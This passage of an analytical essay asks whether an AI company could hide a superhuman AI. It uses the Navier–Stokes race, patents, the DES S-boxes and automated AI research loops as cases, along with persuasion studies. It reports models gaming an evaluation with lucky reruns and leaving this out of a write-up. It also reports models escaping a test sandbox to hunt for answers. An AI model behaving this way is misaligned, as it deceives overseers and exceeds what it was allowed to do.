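| September 5 | OpenAI's agents finish a Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours |
| September 6 | OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean and talks to Buckmaster |
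| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their Euler result |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes its proof |

The OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Buckmaster agrees on what set off the effort. He says OpenAI told him, after some delay, that it had sent its first prompt only after information about his work reached the company (Willison 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*).

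The two sides disagree about what else may have reached OpenAI. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, and OpenAI's proof, like their work, used a smooth outside force, an approach that hardly anyone else was pursuing. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those drafts and says he got no answer. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the project, told reporters that neither the researchers nor the agents had seen the pair's work before it was public, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges*. OpenAI said it had given separate groups of agents every version of the problem, with and without an outside force. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

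Buckmaster said Bubeck wanted Alpöge off a joint paper because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit and apologized for one remark.

News of the result reached a rival company ten days after the two people responsible finished checking their work. They had solved one related problem, but the rumor was that they had solved two Millennium problems. Many people also credited Anthropic, although the work was a private collaboration that relied partly on OpenAI's models. In terms of the exposure argument, observers noticed an anomaly quickly but misattributed it.

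OpenAI wanted the proof for itself and wasn't trying to find out what Anthropic had, so it didn't need the right attribution. About 10,000 agents worked on the proof at once, and executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Kahn gives estimates from about $2 million to $22.5 million. Willison compares the episode to computer security, where a rumor that a program has a flaw can now be enough for other people's agents to find it. If he is right, a company that keeps a discovery secret also has to hide that there is something to discover.

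This worked only because OpenAI had a new model that was strong enough. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the model was not publicly available, and OpenAI described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the best model it was selling. If one company's AI were far ahead of everyone else's, its rivals might hear a similar rumor, spend the same millions and find nothing. The episode is therefore good evidence that news spreads quickly between close competitors, but weaker evidence that competitors could catch up with a company with a large hidden lead.

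### What a patent gives away

There is almost no money in theorems, so a company that wanted to profit from its AI's research would look for inventions and then have to decide whether to patent them.

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from filing, in exchange for explaining the invention to the public. In the United States and most other countries, the patent office publishes an application 18 months after the earliest filing date, and competitors can then read it. An American applicant who promises not to seek patents abroad can ask the office not to publish the application until it grants the patent. The government can also order an applicant to keep an invention secret for national security, but the government itself would still know about it.

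A patent application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person in the field to make and use it, but does not have to explain how anyone thought of the invention. Competitors who read a patent on a battery designed by a hidden AI would therefore learn a lot about the battery but nothing directly about the AI.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled that only a human being can be an inventor under patent law, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. People may still use AI as a tool. In guidance issued in November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office compares AI to laboratory equipment and applies the ordinary test of whether a person conceived the invention. Conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in one's own mind. An engineer who asked an AI for a better battery and received a finished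 design would probably fail that test.

The company could name the engineer as the inventor anyway. The patent office normally presumes that applicants have named the right people, so an examiner would have little reason to ask. Suing a competitor for copying the battery would be a serious risk, because the competitor could demand laboratory records and question the named inventor under oath, and a patent with no true human inventor is invalid.

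The number and range of patents could also attract attention. Competitors routinely search new applications, and an AI company that suddenly sought patents on batteries, enzymes and turbine blades would look stranger than one whose revenue had grown faster than expected. The AI company could file through separate companies, as Tegmark's Omegas did with their start-ups, but each would need its own plausible inventors.

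### The price of trade secrecy

A company could instead patent nothing and rely on trade secrecy. The law protects a trade secret against theft for as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to guard it, and this protection requires no inventor or publication.

Many companies prefer secrecy to patents even when they have nothing unusual to hide. In 1994 Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing, and published the results in 2000. Respondents said secrecy had effectively protected about 51 percent of their new products, being first to market about 53 percent, and patents only 35 percent. For new manufacturing processes, which competitors can't buy and take apart, the figures were about 51 percent for secrecy and 23 percent for patents.

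In a 2008 article, Ashish Arora, Marco Ceccagnoli and Cohen used the same survey to estimate what patents are worth. They found that patenting raises the value of the inventions companies choose to patent by roughly 50 percent. Patenting most other inventions would lower their value, because of the cost and because competitors would learn from the application.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a company would lose by never patenting. The laboratories sought patents on about 49 percent of their new products. If each product is worth $100 without a patent, and those 49 percent are worth $150 with one, a hundred products are worth $12,450 when the company patents 49 of them and $10,000 when it patents none, a loss of about 20 percent. For processes, where the laboratories sought patents on about 31 percent, the loss is about 13 percent. Companies probably patent their better inventions.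 If those were worth twice as much as the others even without a patent, the loss on products would rise to about 25 percent.

A company could easily accept that in order to protect an AI worth far more than any one invention. But industries vary widely around that average. Patents matter much more for drugs, because a competitor can analyze a pill and copy it. Public registers of clinical trials would also reveal a new drug years before the company could sell it. The safest inventions would be ones the company used itself and never sold, such as a cheaper way to make a chemical or, for an AI company, a better way to train AI.

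The survey is more than 30 years old, and secrecy may protect a discovery less now than it did then. A trade secret gives its owner no rights against someone who makes the same discovery independently. Doing so might have taken a competitor years in 1994, but OpenAI needed 88 hours for its Navier–Stokes result.

### The tables inside DES

Publishing a design can also unintentionally reveal a secret, but outsiders may not recognize it. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is the best-documented case.

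In the early 1970s the American government wanted a standard cipher for banks and other civilian users. IBM proposed one, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, advised on the design. The government published it in 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES scrambles a message in 64-bit blocks, using a secret 56-bit key and 16 rounds of the same operation. In each round the data pass through eight fixed tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The government published the tables but kept the reasons for choosing them secret.

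Outsiders were suspicious almost at once. In 1976 Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford examined the S-boxes and found patterns that seemed too regular to be accidental. They worried that the NSA might have built in a trapdoor that would let it read other people's messages. A Senate committee investigated and reported in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but the reasons for the patterns stayed secret and many cryptographers remained suspicious.

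The explanation came around 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new way of attacking ciphers, called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in certain chosen bits, then compares the results. If the cipher's tables are badly chosen, a given difference between inputs produces a particular difference between outputs more often than it should. The attacker can work out parts of the key by following these differences through successive rounds of encryption.

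The method was very effective against several other ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. Breaking the full cipher took about 2^47 (140 trillion) chosen messages, more than any real attacker could hope to obtain. When Biham and Shamir made small changes to the S-boxes, the cipher usually became much weaker, so it looked as if the designers had known about the attack.

In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), wrote that the team had known of differential cryptanalysis since 1974 and had chosen the cipher's S-boxes to withstand it. IBM kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because explaining the S-boxes would have revealed the attack, which also worked against other countries' ciphers.

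The trace of a secret capability sat in a public document for about 15 years. Some of the best cryptographers outside government studied it, and within about a year one group noticed odd patterns. They suspected a trapdoor, which was a more familiar explanation, but the patterns made the cipher stronger. Outsiders recognized this only after they had discovered the attack for themselves, and by then the secret had lost most of its value.

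An AI's designs could contain similar traces. Engineers might find that a strange feature of a chip worked extremely well without understanding what its designer knew. They would probably work it out faster than the cryptographers did, because they have AI of their own to help, but a superhuman AI's design could also be harder to explain.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

A company that publishes nothing leaves no traces of this kind, but its silence can also be a clue. In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without anything hitting them. They announced the result in the American journal *Physical Review* and were disappointed when nobody responded.

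By early 1942 Flyorov was an air force lieutenant stationed near the city of Voronezh. The staff of the city's university had left because of the war, but its library was still there, and he went through the foreign physics journals looking for replies to his paper. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission, the splitting of atoms.

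This was strange, because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics. A review by Louis Turner had covered about a hundred papers from the first year after its discovery. The physicist Leo Szilard had urged his colleagues since 1939 to keep their results from Germany, and in 1940 a committee under Gregory Breit began asking American journals to hold papers back. Flyorov didn't know about these efforts, but he concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to several scientists and officials, and in April 1942 to Stalin.

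Flyorov was right, although it is hard to say how much difference his letter made. Soviet spies had reported on British atomic research in the autumn of 1941, and the letter was one of several warnings before Stalin approved a modest uranium program in September 1942.

His inference worked because he knew the field and who ought to have been publishing in it, and all of them had stopped at about the same time. He could also find no ordinary explanation, since physicists in a country still at peace in 1940 had no obvious reason to lose interest in their most exciting problem. Even so, nearly two years passed between the start of the silence and his letter. He could infer from the silence that a project probably existed, but not how far it had got, and the first controlled chain reaction was still eight months away when he wrote.

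### Whether an AI lab's silence would mean anything

AI companies have been disclosing less about their research for years, for reasons unrelated to a hidden superhuman AI. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some of its most commercially important papers by six months. Safe Superintelligence has published almost nothing about its research since its founding.

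Labs also publish less because they fear competitors, so a cut in publications is weak evidence of a hidden breakthrough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab with a breakthrough has a 90 percent chance of cutting back and a lab without one has a 60 percent chance. By Bayes' rule, a cut then multiplies the odds of a breakthrough by only 1.5. A whole field of physics was much less likely to fall silent in 1940 without a secret project. If that chance was 2 percent, and the chance with a secret project was again 90 percent, the silence multiplied Flyorov's odds of a secret project by 45.

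Silence on a single subject could still be informative. Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, while they continued to publish on other subjects. If a lab stopped publishing on one training method but continued to publish on most other subjects, and the researchers who had written about that method still worked there and declined to discuss it, a competitor would have good reason to wonder why. Competitors might be the only ones to notice, and they would have little reason to tell the public.

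OpenAI and Anthropic have both been announcing major mathematical results in 2026, so a year without any would now look odd to observers. But the companies could say that they were slowing down for safety, or that they had moved their computing power to more useful work, and either explanation might well be true.

A company can also avoid the silence by continuing to publish minor work. From 1986 the mathematician Andrew Wiles spent about seven years working on Fermat's Last Theorem, then unproved, and told almost nobody. According to Simon Singh's book about the theorem, Wiles had nearly finished a large piece of unrelated research when he started. He published it in small installments, about one every six months, so that his colleagues would think he was working as usual. They apparently suspected nothing. An AI company could do this more easily, because its AI could write the minor papers.

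## Using the AI only to build better AI

Andrew Wiles could hide seven years of work because it produced nothing his colleagues could see until he finished. A company could get much the same protection by using a hidden AI only for AI research. The gain would be a better AI, which would stay on the company's own computers while its sales, products and papers remained ordinary. This is probably the most serious objection to the exposure argument.

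### How the loop works

A company trains a language model in two main stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict enormous amounts of text, and post-training then improves how it answers questions and carries out tasks. Better methods, better data and more efficient code can all produce a better model from the same computing power, and an AI can help to find them. One turn of the loop goes like this:

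1. The AI studies the results of earlier experiments and suggests a change, such as a new way of choosing training data.
2. It writes the code and tries the change on a small model, which takes hours instead of months.
3. The company keeps the changes that help and checks that they still help on larger models and in combination.
4. It trains a new model using all of them.
5. The new model replaces the old one as the researcher, and the loop starts again.

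AI already does some of these steps without much human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from fairly vague instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent about two days trying to speed up the training of nanochat, a small language model built by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11 percent.

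Gains like these can add up without any single breakthrough. The same essay describes a public contest to reach GPT-2's level as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 steps. That is a 32-fold improvement, but the average step saved only about 4.4 percent. If a company made the same kind of improvements to its own models, outsiders would not see them.

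Stix and colleagues expect the loop to favor whichever company is already ahead. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so the company that automates their work first can extend its lead. They call this a "winner takes all" dynamic.

### How large the hidden lead could become

The size of the lead depends mainly on how much faster the company's research runs than its rivals'. Suppose it runs m times as fast, and measure progress in months of work at the rivals' speed. After t months the rivals have made t months of progress and the company has made mt, so its lead is

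mt − t = (m − 1)t months.

After a year, the lead is 6 months if m = 1.5 and 24 months if m = 3. The company can keep the whole lead secret because its releases need only match its rivals'.

Ordinary release delays make a secret model somewhat harder to detect. If the company already released its models three months after building them, waiting another six months would bring the gap to nine, still within the three to nine months that Kokotajlo considers typical. An outsider who learned of the gap could take it for a slow release.

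It is easy to overestimate the lead with this formula, because m is the company's research speed relative to that of its rivals, who also use AI. If a hidden AI doubled the speed of the company's research and publicly known AI made its rivals 1.6 times as fast, m would be 2/1.6, or 1.25, and the lead after a year would be only three months.

Computing power also limits m. In a made-up example, thinking and programming take 60 percent of a research project's time, and waiting for experiments takes 40 percent. If AI makes the thinking and programming five times as fast, the project takes 0.6/5 + 0.4 = 52 percent as long, so research runs about 1.9 times as fast. Even an AI that thought and programmed instantly would make research only 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

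Estimates for real companies show the same gap between faster work and faster progress. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) put the engineering speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times in April, but the speedup in overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Progress speeds up less because engineering is only part of the work, experiments need computing power, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data. At m = 1.2, a company would gain 2.4 months on its rivals in a year.

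Researchers disagree widely about how much a larger speedup would achieve. Anthropic estimated that to double overall progress, AI would have to raise its staff's productivity by about ten times as much as it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the safety organization Redwood Research, takes that to mean making staff roughly 40 times as fast, but guesses that five times as fast would be enough to double progress. If so, a hidden AI only somewhat better than today's could build up a large lead, but if the true figure is 40, the company would probably need more computing power as well as a better AI.

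A superhuman AI might partly make up for limited computing power by choosing experiments well. In Keren's chess simulations, one well-chosen engine move helped more than five random ones. Similarly, an AI that could predict which large training runs would fail might save a company months of computing.

The formula also treats m as fixed. In practice a better AI would do better research, which would raise m. But the easiest improvements run out first, and rivals can catch up cheaply by copying ideas that leak, so a large lead may be harder to extend. Suppose that m starts at 1.5 and that each month of lead changes it by c. The lead L then grows at a rate of 0.5 + cL, and after t months it is

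L = (0.5/c)(e^(ct) − 1).

If c is zero, this becomes the simple formula again. The values of c below are invented.

| Effect of each month of lead on m | Lead after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 0.05 | 8.2 months | 23.2 months | 50.5 months |
| None | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Lowers it by 0.05 | 4.5 months | 7.0 months | 8.3 months |

The lead grows faster every year in the first row, but in the last row it can never pass 10 months, however long the company keeps its secret. Outsiders watching ordinary releases couldn't tell the two cases apart, and during the first year the company might not be able to either.

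### AlphaEvolve's unannounced year

Google's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, is the best-documented case of a company using AI to improve its own computing without telling the public. When Google announced it in May 2025, the agent had already been improving the company's data centers, chips and AI training (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Google's Gemini language models write many candidate programs, automatic tests score them, and the agent builds the next round from the best ones. This works only for problems where a computer can score the answers.

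AlphaEvolve discovered a rule for Borg, the software that assigns work to machines in Google's data centers. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, and the rule reduces that waste. On average, it recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google had used the rule for more than a year before announcing it.

A second announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), added further savings a year later. All of these figures come from Google.

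| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain | Year announced |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment of work in data centers | 0.7 percent of computing resources recovered | 2025 |
| A piece of code used in training Gemini | 23 percent faster, cutting total training time by 1 percent | 2025 |
| FlashAttention, a widely used piece of AI code | Up to 32.5 percent faster | 2025 |
| Rules for what to keep in fast memory | Two days of work instead of months | 2026 |
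| Google's Spanner database | 20 percent less surplus writing to storage | 2026 |
| Storage space taken up by software | Nearly 9 percent less | 2026 |

The largest percentage improvements apply to small parts of the whole. The two figures for Gemini are consistent if the improved code accounted for about 5 percent of training time. A training run of 100 days would take 99, which is useful but would hardly change m. The engineering time saved may matter more, because AlphaEvolve cut the tuning of such code from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

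No outsider seems to have noticed the new Borg rule during its first year. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reported as news that the agent had been "quietly at work inside Google for over a year." It is hard to see what could have given it away. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $52 billion on capital equipment in 2024, and 0.7 percent of that is about $370 million, too little for anyone to pick out of its accounts.

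Anyone who had somehow seen the improvement would have had an ordinary explanation for it, because Google's staff improve Borg all the time. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes another scheduling method that Google uses. The method predicts how long each virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a real one with others, will keep running. It then groups those likely to finish at about the same time, which leaves more real machines empty for other work.

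Outsiders could have learned more from Google's AI chips. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary parts from one of their circuits, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, later called one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs counterintuitive yet efficient. An outsider who examined such a chip might find an odd design without learning who or what had thought of it, as with the tables inside DES.

This case shows that a company can keep a small gain from AI secret for a year. It is weaker evidence that a company could hide a large gain, since Google wasn't building up a big secret lead and chose to announce the results itself. Outsiders don't know how many similar gains other companies have kept secret.

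### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on its internal use of AI. In its October 2026 securities filing, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined an earlier figure showing that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as they did between 2021 and 2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he found that under several standard economic models, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and his assumption about quality is generous.

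A better measure is how much of the work AI can lead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how the staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Since the evaluator was also Claude, people outside the company might have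 reached a different figure.

METR's assessment in October was more direct, because it looked at how fast the models were improving. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. It attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI, mostly through the help it gave human researchers. A doubling doesn't mean m is 2, because the comparison is with Anthropic's own past, and its rivals have sped up too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

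Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the harder job of inventing a new training method (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on AI chips and asked them to beat a strong existing method of post-training. It compared their results with a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had internet access or had seen the paper about that invention.

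Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain by a generous count. But its version made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch adjusted for that. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Two newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, did better but still fell short of the human method.

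AI can lead a quarter of a company's research work and still fail this test, because much research is running experiments, fixing code and reading results. AI has become very good at repeating other people's work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published results from the original code and data, rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum in 15 months. AI's judgment about what to do next has also improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude, at difficult points in real research, chose the same next step as the human researcher 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

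Epoch tested only two models on one problem with a small budget, and AI companies have stronger models. A superhuman AI would presumably pass. But judging by the test, a company probably couldn't yet leave the loop running by itself.

The two models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Sol's write-up didn't mention this. A company with a secret project would want very few employees, but it would need some to check an AI that behaved like this.

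Anthropic introduced its measurements by observing that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." Testing public models is a poor substitute. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even these models' research abilities are getting harder to measure.

### Whether the AI can learn enough in private

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that this would quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything else. The title comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Reed argues that an AI improving itself in an isolated data center would score higher and higher on the company's own tests, but many of those gains would not carry over to the outside world.

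Reed observes that AI gets good at what it can practice. Programmers leave behind vast amounts of code, and a computer can run new code to see if it works. For most other jobs, the available text only describes the work. Nobody has a comparable archive of successful negotiations, for instance. Reed compares training on such text to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Even for programming, automatic tests can mislead. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark.

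A better AI might need fewer examples, but Reed argues that many tasks have no useful examples at all. He argues that simulation wouldn't help either, because simulating a market requires knowing what customers want, and customers only reveal this by choosing between real products. The company might instead build an AI that learns quickly on the job once it leaves the data center, but Reed doubts that researchers could tell which learning method was best without a wide range of real problems to test the methods on.

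If Reed is right, the exposure argument regains some force. A company could secretly build an AI superhuman at programming and AI research, but it would have to put the AI to work among customers before the AI became superhuman at running a business. Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to internal deployment.

His argument still leaves the company several ways around the problem. It could sell a weaker model and, with customers' permission, train the hidden one on records of how they used it. Those records would be less useful than records of how people responded to the better model's work, but they would still contain real problems and outcomes. The company could also set up small businesses for practice, and Reed acknowledges that AI labs might recreate parts of the economy themselves.

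An AI could also get feedback in some valuable fields without having any customers. A computer can check a proof, as one did in November with Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an AI could test its predictions against daily financial market prices without trading. Reed calls part of his case a guess, and his case seems strongest for work that depends on persuading, managing or pleasing people.

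His worry also applies to AI research. When Fable 5 and Sol repeated training runs until they got a lucky score, they were optimizing the score rather than improving the method. A company could catch this by training a full-sized model and testing it widely, but that takes time and a lot of computing power.

An AI can improve its training code on chips the company already owns, but a better chip would take months to produce and require showing the design to a manufacturer. Testing new drugs or materials would require laboratories, supplies and usually outside contractors. Each of these slows the loop and adds people who might ask questions, so the loop is easiest to hide when it is limited to software.

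### Paying for the computers

The loop also needs money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At the third-quarter rate, the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand in October would last more than three years. If its computing costs kept growing about fourfold a year, as they have been, the money would last only about 15 months. Both estimates ignore all other expenses.

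A company that uses its secret AI only to build better AI can't continue for long without revenue or new investors. It can find as many paying customers as it likes for weaker models, but serving them takes chips away from research. If it moved too many chips to the hidden project, customers would notice slow answers and tight usage limits. They would probably blame high demand, since AI companies have often been short of computing power, but some would leave for a competitor.

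Safe Superintelligence has no customers and so avoids this conflict, but it can afford far fewer chips.

### Using the lead

Using the AI only to build better AI delays exposure for a company that eventually wants more than a better AI. To make money from its lead, the company would have to trade, sell products or license inventions, and each of these would still have limits, such as market impact.

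The company also couldn't release a large lead quickly without attracting attention. If it had a secret lead of 24 months and let its public models improve 10 percent faster than its rivals', it would take 20 years to release the whole lead. If it released everything at once, customers would notice within hours.

By then, noticing might not help much. The company would have chosen the date and could have spent the time before it preparing for the reaction. A rival that saw the new model would learn that such an AI was possible and might copy some of what it did, but would still be two years of research behind. Under the earlier estimate of a 2.4-month gain per year, rivals would have a much better chance, since they could catch up with one good release. So the danger of using the AI only to build better AI depends less on whether the secret eventually comes out than on m, which outsiders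 can't measure from the company's sales or products.

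## Influence and intrusion, which never appear in the accounts

Besides building a technical lead, a company could use a hidden AI to gain other advantages without selling anything. It could use the AI to persuade people, such as voters deciding on a law or an official deciding on a permit, or to break into computers and read what a rival or a government wants to keep private.

Influence and intrusion wouldn't show up in revenue or patents. If the AI talked a legislature out of an expensive rule, the company's accounts wouldn't list the cost it avoided. Stolen research plans would at most speed up the company's own research, which outsiders can't measure. The evidence would have to come from the people the AI persuaded or the owners of the computers it broke into.

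### What AI can do in an open argument

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Half the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. For comparison, other participants chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

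The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more. AI later beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

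The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. A company that wanted its AI to pass for a person online would probably have to limit it in the same way, but the AI could still run a million such conversations at once.

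AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Those participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but they could see that somebody was arguing with them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that tried to hide that it was arguing. The study randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a custom-built chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

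Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Random assignment made the groups alike, so the difference is a rough measure of how much concealment weakened the chatbot's influence. Staying inconspicuous removed about nine-tenths of the effect, even though the covert chatbot had eight weeks to persuade people. It had to wait until users mentioned the policy, and even then it couldn't press its case without giving itself away.

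Hiding the motive seems to matter much less than having to wait for an opening. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers had an AI argue against people's conspiracy beliefs. When they warned participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points. That was about 1.8 points less than without the warning, a difference small enough to be chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing persuasive intent did reduce persuasion. If anything, people are harder to persuade when they know a chatbot is trying to, so the covert chatbot should have had a small advantage, but it did far worse because it had so little opportunity to argue.

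Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. That seems right for today's chatbots, but a superhuman AI might be much better at steering a conversation toward its topic or finding the one argument that would move a particular person. However, if AI persuades mainly by supplying more facts, the time people are willing to spend reading would limit even a superhuman one.

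The result could also differ for another target. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling participants. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled how often people chose a sponsored book. Most people presumably care less about which book they get than about economic policy, so their choice of book is easier to influence. But a company that used this method to sell its own products would still earn revenue that others could see.

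A company might also need to convince only one official. The AI could then write the arguments and a human lobbyist could present them, which would hide the AI but not the persuasion. The drawback that Velez and colleagues measured would not apply, because officials expect lobbyists to try to persuade them.

There is some evidence that people are poor at delivering an AI's arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of their debaters a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters improved by only about one point, which could have been chance. But they couldn't consult the AI during the new conversations, whereas a lobbyist could bring a written brief and consult the AI again between meetings.

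### Looking for a shift in public opinion

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 million voters use a company's chatbot and half of them oppose a law the company wants. If covert persuasion won over 1 percent of those opponents, 100,000 people would switch sides. That would decide only a very close vote in an electorate of 150 million.

A typical political poll, which questions about 1,000 people, couldn't detect it. Even if support for the law rose by a full percentage point across the whole electorate, pollsters would need to question about 45,000 people before the change and another 45,000 after it for the difference to reach z = 3. Polls that large still wouldn't show why people had changed their minds.

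*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for such an effect in the American midterm elections in November, reasoning that successful AI campaigning would produce a late swing that the polls partly missed. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that. But the polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is good evidence against a large effect from those advertisements, but little evidence against a small one, since a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect.

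The campaigns also had trouble getting voters to listen. One reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters its chatbots texted replied. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that attention is the main bottleneck. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. By that estimate, a campaign using AI could persuade at most about twice as many voters for the same money.

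An AI company with a popular chatbot already has people's attention, so it could influence them more effectively than a campaign could. It would also be easier to catch, because outsiders can ask a public chatbot about the same policy thousands of times and check whether the answers favor one side. The company could bias the answers only for selected users, but those users would still have the conversations in their chat histories.

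Fake accounts on social media avoid this problem but create others. Tadepalli writes that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of such accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China. He doubts the accounts convinced anyone.

### The Hugging Face breach

No company is known to have used a hidden AI to break into a rival's computers. In July 2026, though, OpenAI's models broke into another company's by accident. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards. The models got out of the isolated test environment and went looking for the answers to the test. They guessed that the answers might be at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

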